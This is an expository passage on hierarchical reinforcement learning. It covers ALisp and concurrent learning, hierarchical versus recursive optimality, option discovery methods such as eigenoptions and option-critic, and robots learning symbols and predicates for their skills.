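Russell's group took a different approach, in which people write a program and mark the places where they do not know what it should do. *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell) describes the early form of this idea, the hierarchy of abstract machines. Each machine is a small controller that follows fixed steps and can call other machines. At some points, called choice states, the machine has several ways to continue, and the system learns which to take.

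Ronald Parr used the maze of corridors to test this. The top machine chooses a direction at each intersection, and a second machine takes the robot out of the intersection and down the hallway. When the robot meets an obstacle, it can either follow the wall sideways or take one step back and five steps to the side. These manoeuvres are fully written out, so the robot learns only which hallway to take and, at an obstacle, which manoeuvre to use and on which side. Parr's method needs values only at the choice states, so it stored about 4,300 values for this maze.

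ALisp extends the idea from simple controllers to general programs. It is a version of the programming language Lisp with an added instruction for leaving a choice open. Russell demonstrated it in 2013 with a strategy game in which peasants collect wood and gold. Each step costs a little, collisions bring a penalty, and deliveries to the base bring a reward. The program for one peasant amounts to this:

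- Top level: again and again, **choose** gather-wood or gather-gold.
- Gather-wood: **choose** a forest, navigate to it, get wood, navigate to the base, drop the wood off.
- Gather-gold: **choose** a gold mine, navigate to it, get gold, navigate to the base, drop the gold off.
- Navigate: until the peasant has arrived, **choose** north, south, east, west or no move, and do it.

The programmer has specified that wood comes from forests and must be taken to the base. The system learns which resource to collect next, which forest or mine to visit, and which steps to take to get there. With fewer instructions, it would have more to learn. A program that only repeats "choose one of the seven primitive actions" is also valid ALisp, and it makes the system a flat learner.

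The learner works with a joint state ω = [s, θ], where s is the state of the game and θ is the current position in the program. It needs θ because the program records where the peasant is heading and the game state does not. A step towards the forest is good if the peasant is on the way there and bad if it is on the way home. As in MAXQ, the learner can also split values by subroutine, so that what it learns about navigation does not depend on how much gold is in store.

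The problem is much harder when several peasants act at once. If each of 15 peasants has seven primitive actions, there are 7^15 joint actions at every step, or about 4.7 trillion. *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Marthi, Russell and colleagues, 2005) introduced a version of ALisp in which each peasant runs its own copy of the program, along with algorithms that can stay efficient despite the number of joint choices.

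Even so, a shared reward misleads the learner. If one peasant delivers gold while another stands idle, both receive credit for the delivery. Russell said that this makes learning "hopelessly slow" with many peasants. The remedy is to split the reward as well, so that each peasant's account contains only its own deliveries and collisions. The total value is then the sum of the peasants' separate values:

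Q = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q₁₅

Each Q is still a prediction for the peasants' joint choice, so the learner can account for peasants getting in one another's way. For the game with 15 peasants, Russell compared a flat learner with three that used the partial program: one with a single undivided value, one that split the value by peasant, and one that split it by both peasant and subroutine. He concluded that running many peasants at once disrupts both the assignment of credit and the split by subroutine, and that splitting the reward by peasant restores them. The comparison comes from a single game and from the group that designed the language, but the reason he gives applies to any team that learns from a shared reward. Bai, Russell and Chen (2017) later applied the same method to a simulated football drill in which one side tries to keep the ball. In *Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning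 for RoboCup Keepaway*, they wrote an abstract machine for a single player, ran several copies of it and had the system learn the choices left open.

### The best route and the best permitted route

Like an HTN planner, a learner that keeps to its hierarchy can do no better than a hierarchically optimal policy, which is the best policy the hierarchy permits but may not be the best overall. MAXQ has a weaker guarantee. It converges to what Dietterich calls a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

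An example adapted from his shows the difference. A robot in the left of two rooms has to reach a goal in the right one, at a cost of 1 point a move. The wall between them has an upper and a lower door. From the upper door the goal is two moves away, and from the lower door six. Suppose that the robot starts five moves from the upper door and three from the lower:

- Upper door: 5 + 2 = 7 moves
- Lower door: 3 + 6 = 9 moves

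If the only way out of the room that the programmer supplies is an option that always walks to the lower door, the best permitted route takes nine moves. The robot will never find the seven-move route, however long it trains. If the programmer instead writes a MAXQ subtask called Exit, which is complete when the robot has left the room by either door, the hierarchy permits the seven-move route. The robot still takes the nine-move route, because the lower door is the quickest way to complete Exit.

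The programmer can correct this by rating the two endings of Exit at −2 and −6, the true values of the rest of the journey, but this requires knowing much of the answer beforehand. A method by Dean and Lin (1995) starts with guesses at these values and improves them by solving the problem repeatedly, although this is not always faster than solving it without a hierarchy.

Parr's learning method for abstract machines does find the best permitted policy, and so does the method of Sutton and colleagues for a fixed set of options. With either method, the choice of door can depend on what lies beyond it. The robot must then consider the goal's location while still in the left room, so it loses the state abstraction that made MAXQ fast in the taxi problem. When the goal moves, it also can't simply reuse what it has learned about leaving the room. Dietterich prefers to start with subtasks that ignore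 their surroundings and to relax that restriction where the results are poor.

A small mistake in a hierarchy can keep the robot from ever reaching the goal, which is worse than a detour. In Dietterich's example, the robot can also move west, and the subtask for the right room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the left room, leaves it again and repeats this forever. The rule looks natural because the subtask for the left room also ends when the robot leaves. Dietterich found such errors easy to make even in small problems.

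In a recent survey, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) similarly write that a hierarchy from a human expert can make learning much easier, but one that fits the task badly can slow it down or exclude the best policy. They give the example of a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves the system from learning the motor control but may fail on a door that sticks and needs an unusual push. Keeping every primitive action available would in principle allow the system to learn that push. However, the system would then have to explore all of those actions again, and Dietterich notes that it becomes hard to prove anything about how much the options help.

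### What was left for the machine

In all four systems, people named the abstract actions. The systems differ in how much of the detail people also wrote:

| System | What people supplied | What the program learned |
|---|---|---|
| Options in four rooms (Sutton and colleagues) | Eight hallway options, each with its starting states, full policy and stopping rule | Which option or single move to choose in each cell |
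| Abstract machines in the maze (Parr and Russell) | The machines, their fixed manoeuvres and the points of choice | Which hallway to take, and which manoeuvre to use at an obstacle |
| MAXQ in the taxi problem (Dietterich) | The subtasks, the actions each may use, their end conditions and what each may ignore | The policy inside every subtask, including all the driving |
| ALisp in the resource game (Russell) | The partial program and the division of reward among peasants | Which resource, which forest or mine, and every step of each journey |

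People also supplied the states, the primitive actions and the reward in each case, but except in the four-rooms planning experiment, they no longer had to write the descriptions of outcomes that hierarchical planners depend on. The learners instead learned from experience how much reward each abstract action leads to. Knowing the reward is less informative than knowing where the action ends. If the goal moves to another room, a model of the hallway options is still correct, but the values learned for the old goal are not.

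Dietterich acknowledged that some readers would be disappointed that MAXQ cannot learn the hierarchy itself. He compared this to the history of belief networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another. At first, experts supplied both the structure and the probabilities. Researchers then found ways to learn the probabilities from data, and later the structure. He hoped later research would automate most of the programmer's work on hierarchies in the same way.

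## Programs that try to discover their own long actions

For more than two decades, reinforcement learning researchers have tried to automate the step that Dietterich left to the programmer, which they call option discovery. Someone who writes hallway options by hand already knows that hallways matter, but a program needs a criterion it can compute, and it is not obvious what that criterion should be.

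In any Markov decision process, some policy that uses only primitive actions collects as much reward as possible, so options can make a good policy easier to find but cannot improve on the best one. The task's reward therefore does not determine which options a program should discover. Klissarov and colleagues compare this with programming. Someone with unlimited time and a single task might write the program in assembly language, which gives the most control over the machine. In practice, programmers accept slower programs so they can use higher-level languages and libraries, whose parts they can reuse.

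### What makes an option good

According to Klissarov and colleagues, options can help an agent explore, plan, work out which earlier decisions led to a reward (credit assignment), and apply what it has learned to new tasks (transfer). The maze of four rooms shows that different benefits can require different options.

If the goal never moves, the option that speeds up planning most is the one that takes the agent from any cell to the goal. But finding that option means solving the whole task, so it saves no work, and it would be of little use if the goal moved to another room.

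If the goal changes from task to task, options that lead to the doorways are better. A doorway is a bottleneck, a state that connects two otherwise separate regions. A program can find bottlenecks by computing each state's betweenness, which measures how often the state lies on the shortest paths between other states. If two rooms of 25 cells share a single doorway, 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of cells have one cell in each room, and every path between such a pair goes through the doorway. Doorway options also speed up credit assignment. However, some methods find bottlenecks too late to help with exploration. A method by McGovern and Barto (2001) compares successful attempts with failed ones, so the agent has to solve the task several times before it has any options.

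Doorway options can even make exploration worse. Suppose an agent explores by choosing at random among four moves and two doorway options. To reach a corner five steps from the nearest doorway, it has to pick at least five single moves in a row, because either option would take it back to a doorway. The chance of that is (4/6)^5, or about 13%, and most such sequences don't lead to the corner. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a random explorer in the four rooms needed more steps on average to get from one cell to another with doorway options than with single moves alone. A planner doesn't have this problem, because it compares all its actions and can ignore an option that doesn't help.

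### Options from the connections between states

Machado and colleagues wanted options that would improve exploration. Their method ignores reward and uses only information about which states connect to which. It treats the states as points in a network, with a link between any two that are one move apart. The matrix A records the links, and the diagonal matrix D records how many links each state has. Their difference is the graph Laplacian:

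L = D − A

An eigenvector e of this matrix is a list of numbers, one for each state, that keeps its proportions when L multiplies it:

L e = λ e

If the eigenvalue λ is small, neighbouring states have similar numbers, so the numbers change gradually across the maze. The program turns each eigenvector into a reward for moving to states with higher numbers:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

In a corridor of three cells, for example, the first eigenvector, with λ = 0, is (1, 1, 1), which rewards no move. The second, with λ = 1, is (1, 0, −1). Each step to the left earns 1 point, and the option stops at the left end, where no move earns more. With the signs reversed, the same eigenvector gives an option that goes to the right end. The third, with λ = 3, is (1, −2, 1), and its reverse leads from either end to the middle. The program has found the ends and the middle of the corridor without anyone specifying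 them. Machado and colleagues call such options eigenoptions.

In the four rooms, the first eigenoptions led to individual rooms, and only the fifth stopped at a doorway. The options also differed in length. In an open 10 × 10 grid, the fourth stopped twice as often as the second. Adding only a few options made exploration worse, because long options kept carrying the agent along the same routes. With enough options, a random explorer got around much faster than with single moves.

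The team then placed the agent in one corner of each maze and a reward in the opposite corner. Eigenoptions improved learning in most cases, and the agent did best with 64 of them, a large number for a grid of 100 cells. The agent used the options only to gather experience, and the policy it learned from that experience consisted of single moves. The experiment therefore supports eigenoptions as a way to explore but doesn't test them as steps in a plan.

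Atari games have too many states to list, so Machado and colleagues worked from a sample of 25,000 transitions between states of the console's memory. This produced 1,024 options. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, option 445 scored 28 points in an episode, close to the best learning programs of the time, although it was built without using reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, some options took the player to staircases, ropes and doors, much like the subgoals other researchers had written by hand for the game. The team went through all 1,024 options and called the evidence anecdotal. An agent given these options would still have to learn which ones are worth using.

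The method is also circular, because the agent needs options to reach remote states but cannot learn how those states connect until it has visited them. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) addresses this with a repeated cycle in which the agent explores, learns a representation of the states it has seen, derives options from that representation and uses them to explore further. In environments with several different layouts, the agent earned higher reward sooner, even counting the time initially spent discovering the options.

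### Options from reward

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, started from the reward instead. People choose the number of options, and the program learns what each one does while it works on the task. Every option may start in any state. The agent then repeats a loop:

1. It chooses an option o and takes an action a from that option's policy.
2. It observes the reward and the next state s′, and updates its estimates of value.
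3. It adjusts the option's policy so that actions of high value become more likely.
4. It adjusts the probability that the option stops in s′.
5. If the option stops, the agent chooses a new one.

The third step follows the rule

θ ← θ + α × Q(s, o, a) × ∂ log π(a | s, o) / ∂θ

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the option's policy π, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Q(s, o, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s while option o is running. Because Q includes reward from the whole task, nobody has to give the option its own subgoal.

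The fourth step depends on the value of arriving in s′ with option o under way:

U(s′, o) = (1 − β) × Q(s′, o) + β × V(s′)

β is the probability that the option stops in s′, Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing it, and V(s′) is the value of making a new choice. Suppose that continuing is worth 0.6 and a new choice 0.5. Then every increase of 0.1 in β lowers U by 0.01, so the program reduces β and the option lasts longer. If the new choice were worth more, the program would increase β. The difference Q(s′, o) − V(s′) is the advantage of the current option. A decade later, *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) draws on the same rule for neural networks that use only some of their parts for each input.

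Bacon and colleagues tested the method in the four rooms, with a goal in the east doorway that moved after 1,000 episodes to a random place in the lower right room. Across 350 runs, agents with four or eight options learned the first task about as fast as flat learners and adapted faster after the goal moved. The options tended to stop near doorways. Nobody had told the program to look for doorways, but the first goal was in one.

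The team also tried eight options on four Atari games. After the same number of training episodes, the program scored higher than DQN, a flat learner, in every game except Ms. Pacman. In a separate run of Seaquest with only two options, one specialised in sequences that included the "up" button and the other in sequences that included "down". That is a sensible way to divide the game, but these options are still much closer to single button presses than to an action like "go to the airport".

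### Why options shrink or take over

In the Atari experiments, options tended to get shorter during training. Klissarov and colleagues describe two ways that methods of this kind fail. Either every option shrinks to a single step, or one option runs for the whole of every episode and the agent never uses the others.

The rule for stopping explains the first form. If the agent always picks the best option available, V(s′) equals the highest Q in that state. The current option's advantage is then zero if it is the best one and negative otherwise, so the update can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Small errors in the estimates probably make this worse by constantly changing which option looks best. If every option stops after one step, the agent makes a new choice at every step, just as a flat learner does.

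The second form is possible because every option can start anywhere and choose any primitive action, so a single option can learn the whole task. Both kinds of collapse can still earn the maximum reward, so learning from reward alone does not prevent them.

To counter this, Bacon and colleagues added a small margin, 0.01, to the advantage. If the best option is worth 0.500 and the current one 0.495, the advantage is −0.005, so the program would normally make stopping more likely. The margin raises the advantage to +0.005, so the program makes stopping less likely instead. Harb and colleagues later justified such a margin as a deliberation cost, a penalty for making a new decision. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) traces the idea to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, which treats the time and effort available for thinking as limited.

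The margin makes options last longer, but people have to choose its size for each task. A margin of 0.01 would hardly matter in Pinball, another of Bacon and colleagues' test tasks, where reaching the target earns 10,000 points. If the margin is larger than anything the agent could gain by switching, the agent never switches, which is the second form of collapse. The margin also doesn't make options stop at useful places.

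Harutyunyan and colleagues (2019) also address these gaps, by training options to end in predictable states. *Attention Option-Critic* (2022) does so by learning what is in effect a separate set of starting states for each option, which should make the program less likely to use one option everywhere.

Another approach rewards the options for being different. In a method called *Diversity is All You Need*, by Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), a second network looks at the state and guesses which option is running. The option z earns

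r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct option and p is how often the agent picks that option. With four equally common options, an option that the network always recognises earns log 4, or about 1.39. If all four behave alike, the network can only guess, q is 1/4 and each earns nothing. Identical options therefore bring no reward. But being recognisable is not the same as being useful. Klissarov and colleagues report that options of this kind can have unpredictable effects, which makes them hard to combine, and that they often cover only a small area. They consider a general solution to option collapse an open problem.

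Even when the options survive, the option-critic and eigenoptions in their original form add only one level above the primitive actions. HEXQ, an older program by Hengst (2002), builds several levels by sorting the variables that describe the state by how often they change. In Dietterich's taxi problem, the taxi's position changes at almost every step and the passenger's location rarely does. A program like HEXQ would look for situations where the passenger's location can change, such as a pickup at a marked square, and make reaching them a subgoal for the lower level. But people first have to describe the state in separate variables, one for the taxi and one for the passenger.

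### How hard it is to find the best options

A more basic difficulty would remain even with a perfect criterion. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) studied a planner that recalculates the value of every state in rounds, as in the four-rooms planning experiment. The problem is to find the smallest set of options that lets the planner finish within a given number of rounds. Each option leads from one particular state to another, and the planner is given an accurate model of it without having to learn or compute it.

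They proved that this problem is NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve every case efficiently, in time that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size, it could also be used to solve a large class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The proof uses one of those problems, set cover, the task of choosing the fewest groups that together contain every element. In Jinnai and colleagues' example, the elements are the numbers 1 to 5 and the groups are {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}. They turn this into a maze in which every element and every group is a state. From an element the agent can move to any group that contains it, and from a group the goal is two moves away. The planner has only two rounds, one too few to plan from an element to the goal. An option that runs from a group straight to the goal saves a round for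 every element in that group. The smallest set of options therefore corresponds to the smallest choice of groups that covers every element. In this example, both groups are needed.

Approximate answers are hard to find too. When each action has only one possible outcome, an algorithm by Jinnai and colleagues finds a set of options that is larger than the smallest possible set by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. When outcomes are uncertain, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result than returning every candidate option, again under standard assumptions about computation. Jinnai and colleagues' algorithm also takes more computation than solving the original task, so they offer it as a benchmark for judging other methods, not as a planning tool.

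The result almost rules out an efficient method that finds the smallest set of options for every problem. Methods could still find good options in most of the mazes, factories or games that people care about, since those may lack the structure that the proof relies on. People who write hierarchies by hand face the same limit, but their hierarchies can be useful without being optimal. The proof also covers only the number of planning rounds, so it does not show how hard it is to find options for exploration or learning.

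Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task with a flat learner. Discovery may therefore not reduce the total learning and computation for an agent that faces one task, but it can for an agent that reuses the same options in many later tasks.

### Subtasks from the agent's own features

Richard Sutton, one of the three researchers who introduced options in 1999, has proposed a middle course between eigenoptions, which ignore reward, and the option-critic, which relies on it completely. In his approach, the agent makes subtasks out of features. A feature is a number that describes some aspect of the situation, such as whether the agent is in a hallway. Each subtask is to reach a state where one feature is high, and the task's ordinary reward still counts along the way. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based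 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this in a gridworld where the goal is worth 1 point and a field of negative rewards lies between the starting point and a hallway.

An option that takes the shortest path to the hallway goes through the field. The reward-respecting option goes around it, along the bottom of the room. Planning with the reward-respecting option was much faster than planning with the shortest-path option or with primitive actions alone, probably because the longer route is part of a good solution and the planner can adopt it in one jump. The model of the shortest-path option correctly predicts a loss, so the planner has to work out the detour from single moves. Eigenoptions can be changed in a similar way. Klissarov and colleagues cite Tse and others (2025), who derived options from a representation that takes reward into account and found that these options explore differently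 around regions of negative reward.

Sutton's agent also learns a model of each option, which predicts where the option ends and how much reward it collects. The option-critic learns only how valuable its options are. People usually give hierarchical planners a description of what each abstract action achieves, but Sutton's agent learns its own.

In 2025 Sutton set out a broader design called OaK (Options and Knowledge), which is still a research programme rather than a finished system. An OaK agent would keep learning new features, turn some of them into subtasks, learn an option and a model for each, and plan with those models. The 2022 program carried out the later steps in a gridworld. Once it had a subtask, it learned the option and the model and planned with them. That experiment doesn't show that an agent could come up with the feature "in a hallway" by itself, or pick it out from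 thousands of others as worth a subtask.

### Language models as a source of options

A program can get subtasks from a language model instead of searching for them. Klissarov and colleagues describe several ways to use such models. The model can compare a written description with the current situation, give feedback on the agent's actions, write a reward function as code, or control the agent's behaviour directly. For a robot in a building, a language model might generate the subtasks "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and write a short program that gives a reward when the robot reaches the stairs. The robot then learns the motor commands through reinforcement learning.

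This avoids much of the work of discovery, because the agent does not have to explore the building to learn that stairs are important. Language models may also be useful for choosing which goals are worth learning. Measures such as novelty can lead an agent to goals that are new but pointless, and Klissarov and colleagues write that nobody has found a general formula for what makes a goal interesting. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who investigated whether a language model's common sense could serve as a measure instead.

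But the names of these options come from human text. People distinguished stairs from the rest of a building long before the model suggested them as a subgoal, so the robot has not invented that level of abstraction. Option 445 in Freeway, by contrast, came from the connections between states of the game, and it had only a number until Machado and colleagues looked at what the chicken did. Language models will probably help most where people have already written about how to divide up a task, and less where no one has worked out a good division.

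## A robot that learns symbols for the skills it was given

Option discovery gives an agent larger actions but usually leaves its description of the world unchanged. As Konidaris points out in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2016), such an agent still has to plan among the original states, however abstract its actions become. For a robot, those states may be camera images and joint angles. Konidaris and his colleagues therefore started with a robot that already had abstract actions, which roboticists call skills, and had a program construct a state abstraction to go with them.

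In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) give the example of a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. For a flat planner, the task is harder in a large grid than in a small one, and harder still in a real room with a real robot. But if the robot has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, all three versions become the same planning problem. Four facts are enough to describe the situation: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open.

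### The symbols that two skills require

In this work, a symbol is a name for a set of states, along with a test the robot uses to check whether its current state is in the set. For example, "at the table" names all the states in which the robot is close enough to a certain table. Designers usually choose symbols by intuition. Konidaris and colleagues instead asked which sets a planner needs in order to determine whether a plan will work.

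Take a plan with two skills, "open the cooler" and then "pick up the bottle". Let Z be the set of states in which the robot might start, and let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of states in which it can run each skill. The planner proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the robot can run the first skill from every possible starting state: Z ⊆ I₁.
2. It works out Z₁, the set of all states in which the first skill might leave the robot. This set is called the image of the skill from Z.
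3. It checks that the robot can run the second skill from every state in the image: Z₁ ⊆ I₂.

Suppose the robot stands in front of the closed cooler with empty grippers, and the bottle is inside. The robot can open the cooler, so the plan passes the first check. Afterwards the lid is open and the bottle is still inside, so the plan passes the second check. If the bottle might be somewhere else, Z₁ also contains states with an empty cooler, and the plan fails the second check. The reverse order fails the first check, because the robot can't take a bottle out of a closed cooler.

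To make a longer plan, the planner repeats the last two steps. Unlike the warehouse planner of Marthi and colleagues, this one can't choose which state in the set results, so the next skill has to work from all of them.

The only sets in this procedure are the possible starting states, the states in which each skill can run, and the images. A planner that can represent these sets can evaluate every plan made of the given skills, and any other correct test has to express the same conditions. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, had already described symbols for preconditions and effects as "both necessary and sufficient". The skills therefore determine which symbols the robot needs. A robot whose skills take it to the middle of each wall needs symbols such as "at the left wall", while a robot in the same room whose skills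 make it follow the walls and stop at corners needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner".

A skill's image, the set of states it can end in from a given set of starting states, can be arbitrarily hard to compute, so the method relies on skills with simple outcomes. The easiest are skills that end in the same small set of states wherever they start, such as driving to a fixed spot. Each needs at most two symbols, one for where it can start and one for where it ends. The program checks, for every pair of skills, whether the second can always follow the first, and records the results in a graph. The planner then only has to find a path through the graph, and can work without the images or joint angles. "Go through the door in front of you" can end in different rooms, but the program can treat it as a separate skill for each door.

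Other skills change some things and leave the rest alone. For example, opening the cooler moves the lid but not the bottle. The image then has two parts:

image = effect ∩ remainder

The effect is what the skill brings about, in this case an open lid. The remainder is what was already true of everything the skill doesn't change, such as the bottle's position. A program can translate this description into STRIPS-style actions, which ordinary planners can use. In the worst case, however, the number of symbols grows exponentially, because the features a skill changes may depend on one another.

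When outcomes are uncertain, the method replaces sets with probability distributions, and the planner estimates the chance that a plan succeeds. Konidaris and colleagues tested this version in a treasure-hunting computer game. The agent learned a description with 345 rules by taking randomly chosen actions. An existing planner then took 0.18 seconds to plan how to get the treasure and return home, which requires at least 42 skills.

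### A cupboard, a light and a bottle

The team also tried the method on a real robot, Anathema Device, which has a wheeled base, two arms and a depth camera. The room contained a cupboard, a cooler, a bottle that could be in either one, and a switch for a bright light inside the cupboard. The robot had to move the bottle from one container to the other.

The order of the steps matters in this room. The robot needs both grippers free to open or close a container, so it can't do either while it holds the bottle. The open cupboard door blocks the switch. When the light is on, the robot can't see well enough to pick up a bottle in the cupboard or put one there.

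People programmed ten skills: driving to the cupboard and to the cooler, opening and closing each, turning the light on and off, and picking up and putting down the bottle. They also put printed markers on or near the objects so the robot could find them when using its skills, but the program that learned the symbols did not use the markers.

The program learned from records of 167 executions of these skills. Each record covered the scene before and after the execution and which skills the robot could run at the time. According to the journal article, people selected the actions by hand to cover the possible situations evenly, although Brown University's *Researchers help robots think and plan in the abstract* describes the researchers letting the robot try out its skills freely. Andersen and Konidaris later showed how to automate the selection.

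The program reduced each state to 30 numbers: 15 that summarised the depth images, three for the robot's position and heading, and 12 for the joints of its arms. It then constructed the description in four steps:

1. For each skill, it learned to recognise the states in which the robot can run it.
2. It found out which of the 30 numbers the skill changes.
3. It split skills that work differently in different situations. Picking up and putting down each became two cases, one for the cooler and one for the cupboard, so the ten skills produced 12 operators, or descriptions of preconditions and effects.
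4. It introduced symbols for the outcomes and used them to write the preconditions and effects of every operator.

The operator for opening the cupboard looks like this:

- Preconditions: symbol1, symbol3, symbol4
- Becomes true: symbol5
- Becomes false: symbol4

The researchers worked out what the symbols meant by plotting examples of the states they covered. Symbol1 means that the robot is in front of the cupboard, and symbol3 means that its arms are in their resting position, so it isn't holding anything. Symbol4 means that the cupboard is closed, and symbol5 means that it is open. There is no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard" because the planner doesn't need one. If the bottle is not in the cooler or the gripper, it must be in the cupboard.

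According to Brown University, the whole description is 126 lines long. Using it, an existing planner took 5 milliseconds to plan moving the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, and 4 milliseconds to plan the reverse. In the first task, the robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It drove to the cupboard, turned off the light and opened the door, and only then went back for the bottle. The shortest possible plan for this task, including closing both containers again at the end, takes 11 skills.

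Konidaris and colleagues call this a very limited demonstration in a room designed to be simple. Planning was faster than aligning the camera images, which sometimes took up to 45 seconds. The learned description also contains mistakes. It includes a 4% chance that the light switch will flip while the robot drives to the cupboard, due to an error in one compressed image. Its 8% chance of failing to open the cooler, however, is realistic, because the lid bounced shut in one of 13 attempts.

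Small chances of failure add up in long plans. If every skill works 95% of the time, a plan of 11 skills runs without a failure about 57% of the time, and a plan of 100 skills less than 1% of the time. The robot replans after every skill, so it can recover from some failures, but long plans still need very reliable skills.

### Building several levels

Once a program has new states to match its skills, it has a smaller planning problem, in which it can look for skills again. Konidaris calls this alternation a skill-symbol loop. In his example, a robot moves an apple back and forth between two boxes. It begins with five skills, including one that places the gripper around the apple and another that tightens the grip, and needs six symbols to plan with them. Since the robot always tightens the grip after placing the gripper, it can merge the two skills into "grab the apple" and then needs only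 five symbols. At the top level, the only skill is to move the apple to the other box, and the only two symbols are for which box the apple is in.

Konidaris tested planning with such a hierarchy in Dietterich's taxi problem. In this version the taxi can put the passenger down anywhere, and the destination is part of the request, not of the state. There are 25 × 25 states with the passenger outside the taxi and 25 with the passenger inside, for a total of 650. Konidaris designed the skills for two higher levels by hand:

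- **Level 1:** drive to each of the four marked squares, pick up the passenger, put the passenger down. Only situations at the marked squares matter, which leaves 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 states.
- **Level 2:** take the passenger to each of the four marked squares. This leaves four states, one for each place where the passenger can be.

For each request, the planner starts at the top and moves down until it finds a level that can express both the starting situation and the goal and that contains a plan. Konidaris compared this with planning in the original 650 states, with and without the added skills:

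| Request | Level used | Hierarchy | Original states with added skills | Original states, single moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the passenger from the blue square to the red one | 2 | under 1 ms | 770 ms | 1,423 ms |
| Same start, but the goal also specifies where the taxi ends up | 1 | 11 ms | 1,011 ms | 1,767 ms |
| Take the passenger to an unmarked square | 0 (original states) | 1,343 ms | 1,174 ms | 1,315 ms |

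For the first request, the skills alone cut planning time by almost half. Adding the new states cut it to less than a millisecond, so the larger actions were much more useful with a matching state abstraction. For the third request, neither higher level can express the goal, so the planner wasted time checking them. Konidaris concludes that deeper hierarchies are not necessarily better. An extra level is worthwhile only if it has far fewer states and the agent can solve many of its tasks there.

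The loop guarantees the downward refinement property, because the agent can carry out every larger skill with the actions of the level below. Programs that start with the states have no such guarantee. In his 2019 review, Konidaris explains that they can easily produce abstract states that no workable set of skills can connect. Starting with the skills avoids this problem, but then "everything hinges on the skill discovery algorithm". The taxi experiment did not include skill discovery, so it tested only the part of the loop that plans with a finished hierarchy.

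### Predicates that apply to any object

The cupboard robot's symbols refer to one particular bottle, cooler and cupboard. Konidaris and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using such symbols in an office would have to learn about picking up each object in each location separately. Predicates that take objects as arguments avoid this. If a robot learns what picking up a block does to Holding(robot, block), it can apply that knowledge to any block.

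Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, had a program invent such predicates. In bilevel planning, an upper search uses predicates to arrange abstract actions, and a lower search fills in details such as the exact position of the gripper. In their block-stacking task, people supply the predicates On and OnTable, which are enough to state the goals. But they don't show whether the robot is holding a block, so the upper search's plan may include stacking a block that the robot hasn't picked up. The program invented four more predicates, which roughly mean "holding", "not holding", "hand empty" and "nothing above".

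The program builds candidate predicates from a grammar, a set of rules for combining simple tests into more complex ones. It then improves its set of predicates step by step, using an estimate of how long planning would take with each set. Measuring the real planning time would be too slow, because the program would have to train neural networks and run the full planner for every set. Instead, it generates abstract plans with each set and uses demonstrations to estimate how likely they are to have a refinement. A set scores poorly if the planner would probably have to work through many unusable abstract plans before finding a good one.

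This approach doesn't require the downward refinement property. Predicates leave out exact positions, so an abstract plan might include putting a block on a table that has no room for it. The lower search tries a limited number of positions and then reconsiders earlier steps. If it still can't find positions that work, the upper search supplies another abstract plan.

Silver and colleagues tested the program in four robotic environments. After learning from 50 to 200 demonstrations, it quickly solved new tasks that involved different numbers of objects and longer plans, and it outperformed six other methods. People supplied the demonstrations, the goal predicates, controllers for actions such as picking up a block, and an exact model of how each action changes the world.

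More recent programs differ in what they learn and where their predicates come from. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) searches for predicates by considering which actions could make them true or false. In a climbing and transport task in the paper, the invented predicates put the actions in order. For example, "pick" requires a predicate that "grasp" makes false, so all the picking has to come first. *Symskill* (2025) learns movements as well as symbols from people's demonstrations. It groups demonstration segments that have the same effects and notes which conditions hold throughout a movement so that the robot can monitor them.

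In *ExoPredicator* (2025), the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes predicates, and a program selects those that help a planner find, with little computation, plans similar to successful demonstrations. The model's instructions include the existing predicates, the robot's goal and rules about what to avoid, such as predicates that describe only an object's position. People still provide an initial vocabulary, demonstrations and guidance on what makes a good predicate. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) also uses large pretrained models to reduce the work of writing predicates, and describes finding a rich set of them as "particularly challenging".

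In *Recover, Discover, Plan* (2026), a robot learns new skills and predicates from its failures, adding to the predicates it already has. The method drops candidates that the robot can't recognise reliably. It then chooses a small set based on whether the resulting operators can reproduce the recorded skill sequences and how many possibilities the planner has to examine.

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, two of the researchers behind the cupboard robot, argue in *Rationally Engineering Rational Robots* (2025) that people should keep supplying some of the structure. They write that several small modules can need exponentially less training data than one large one. They think engineers are good at specifying such structure but worse at specifying the details, which robots should learn. But housework is hard to divide into independent parts. To put away a box of sugar, for example, a robot may have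 to rearrange a shelf, and it mustn't put anything down in front of the pantry door before opening it.

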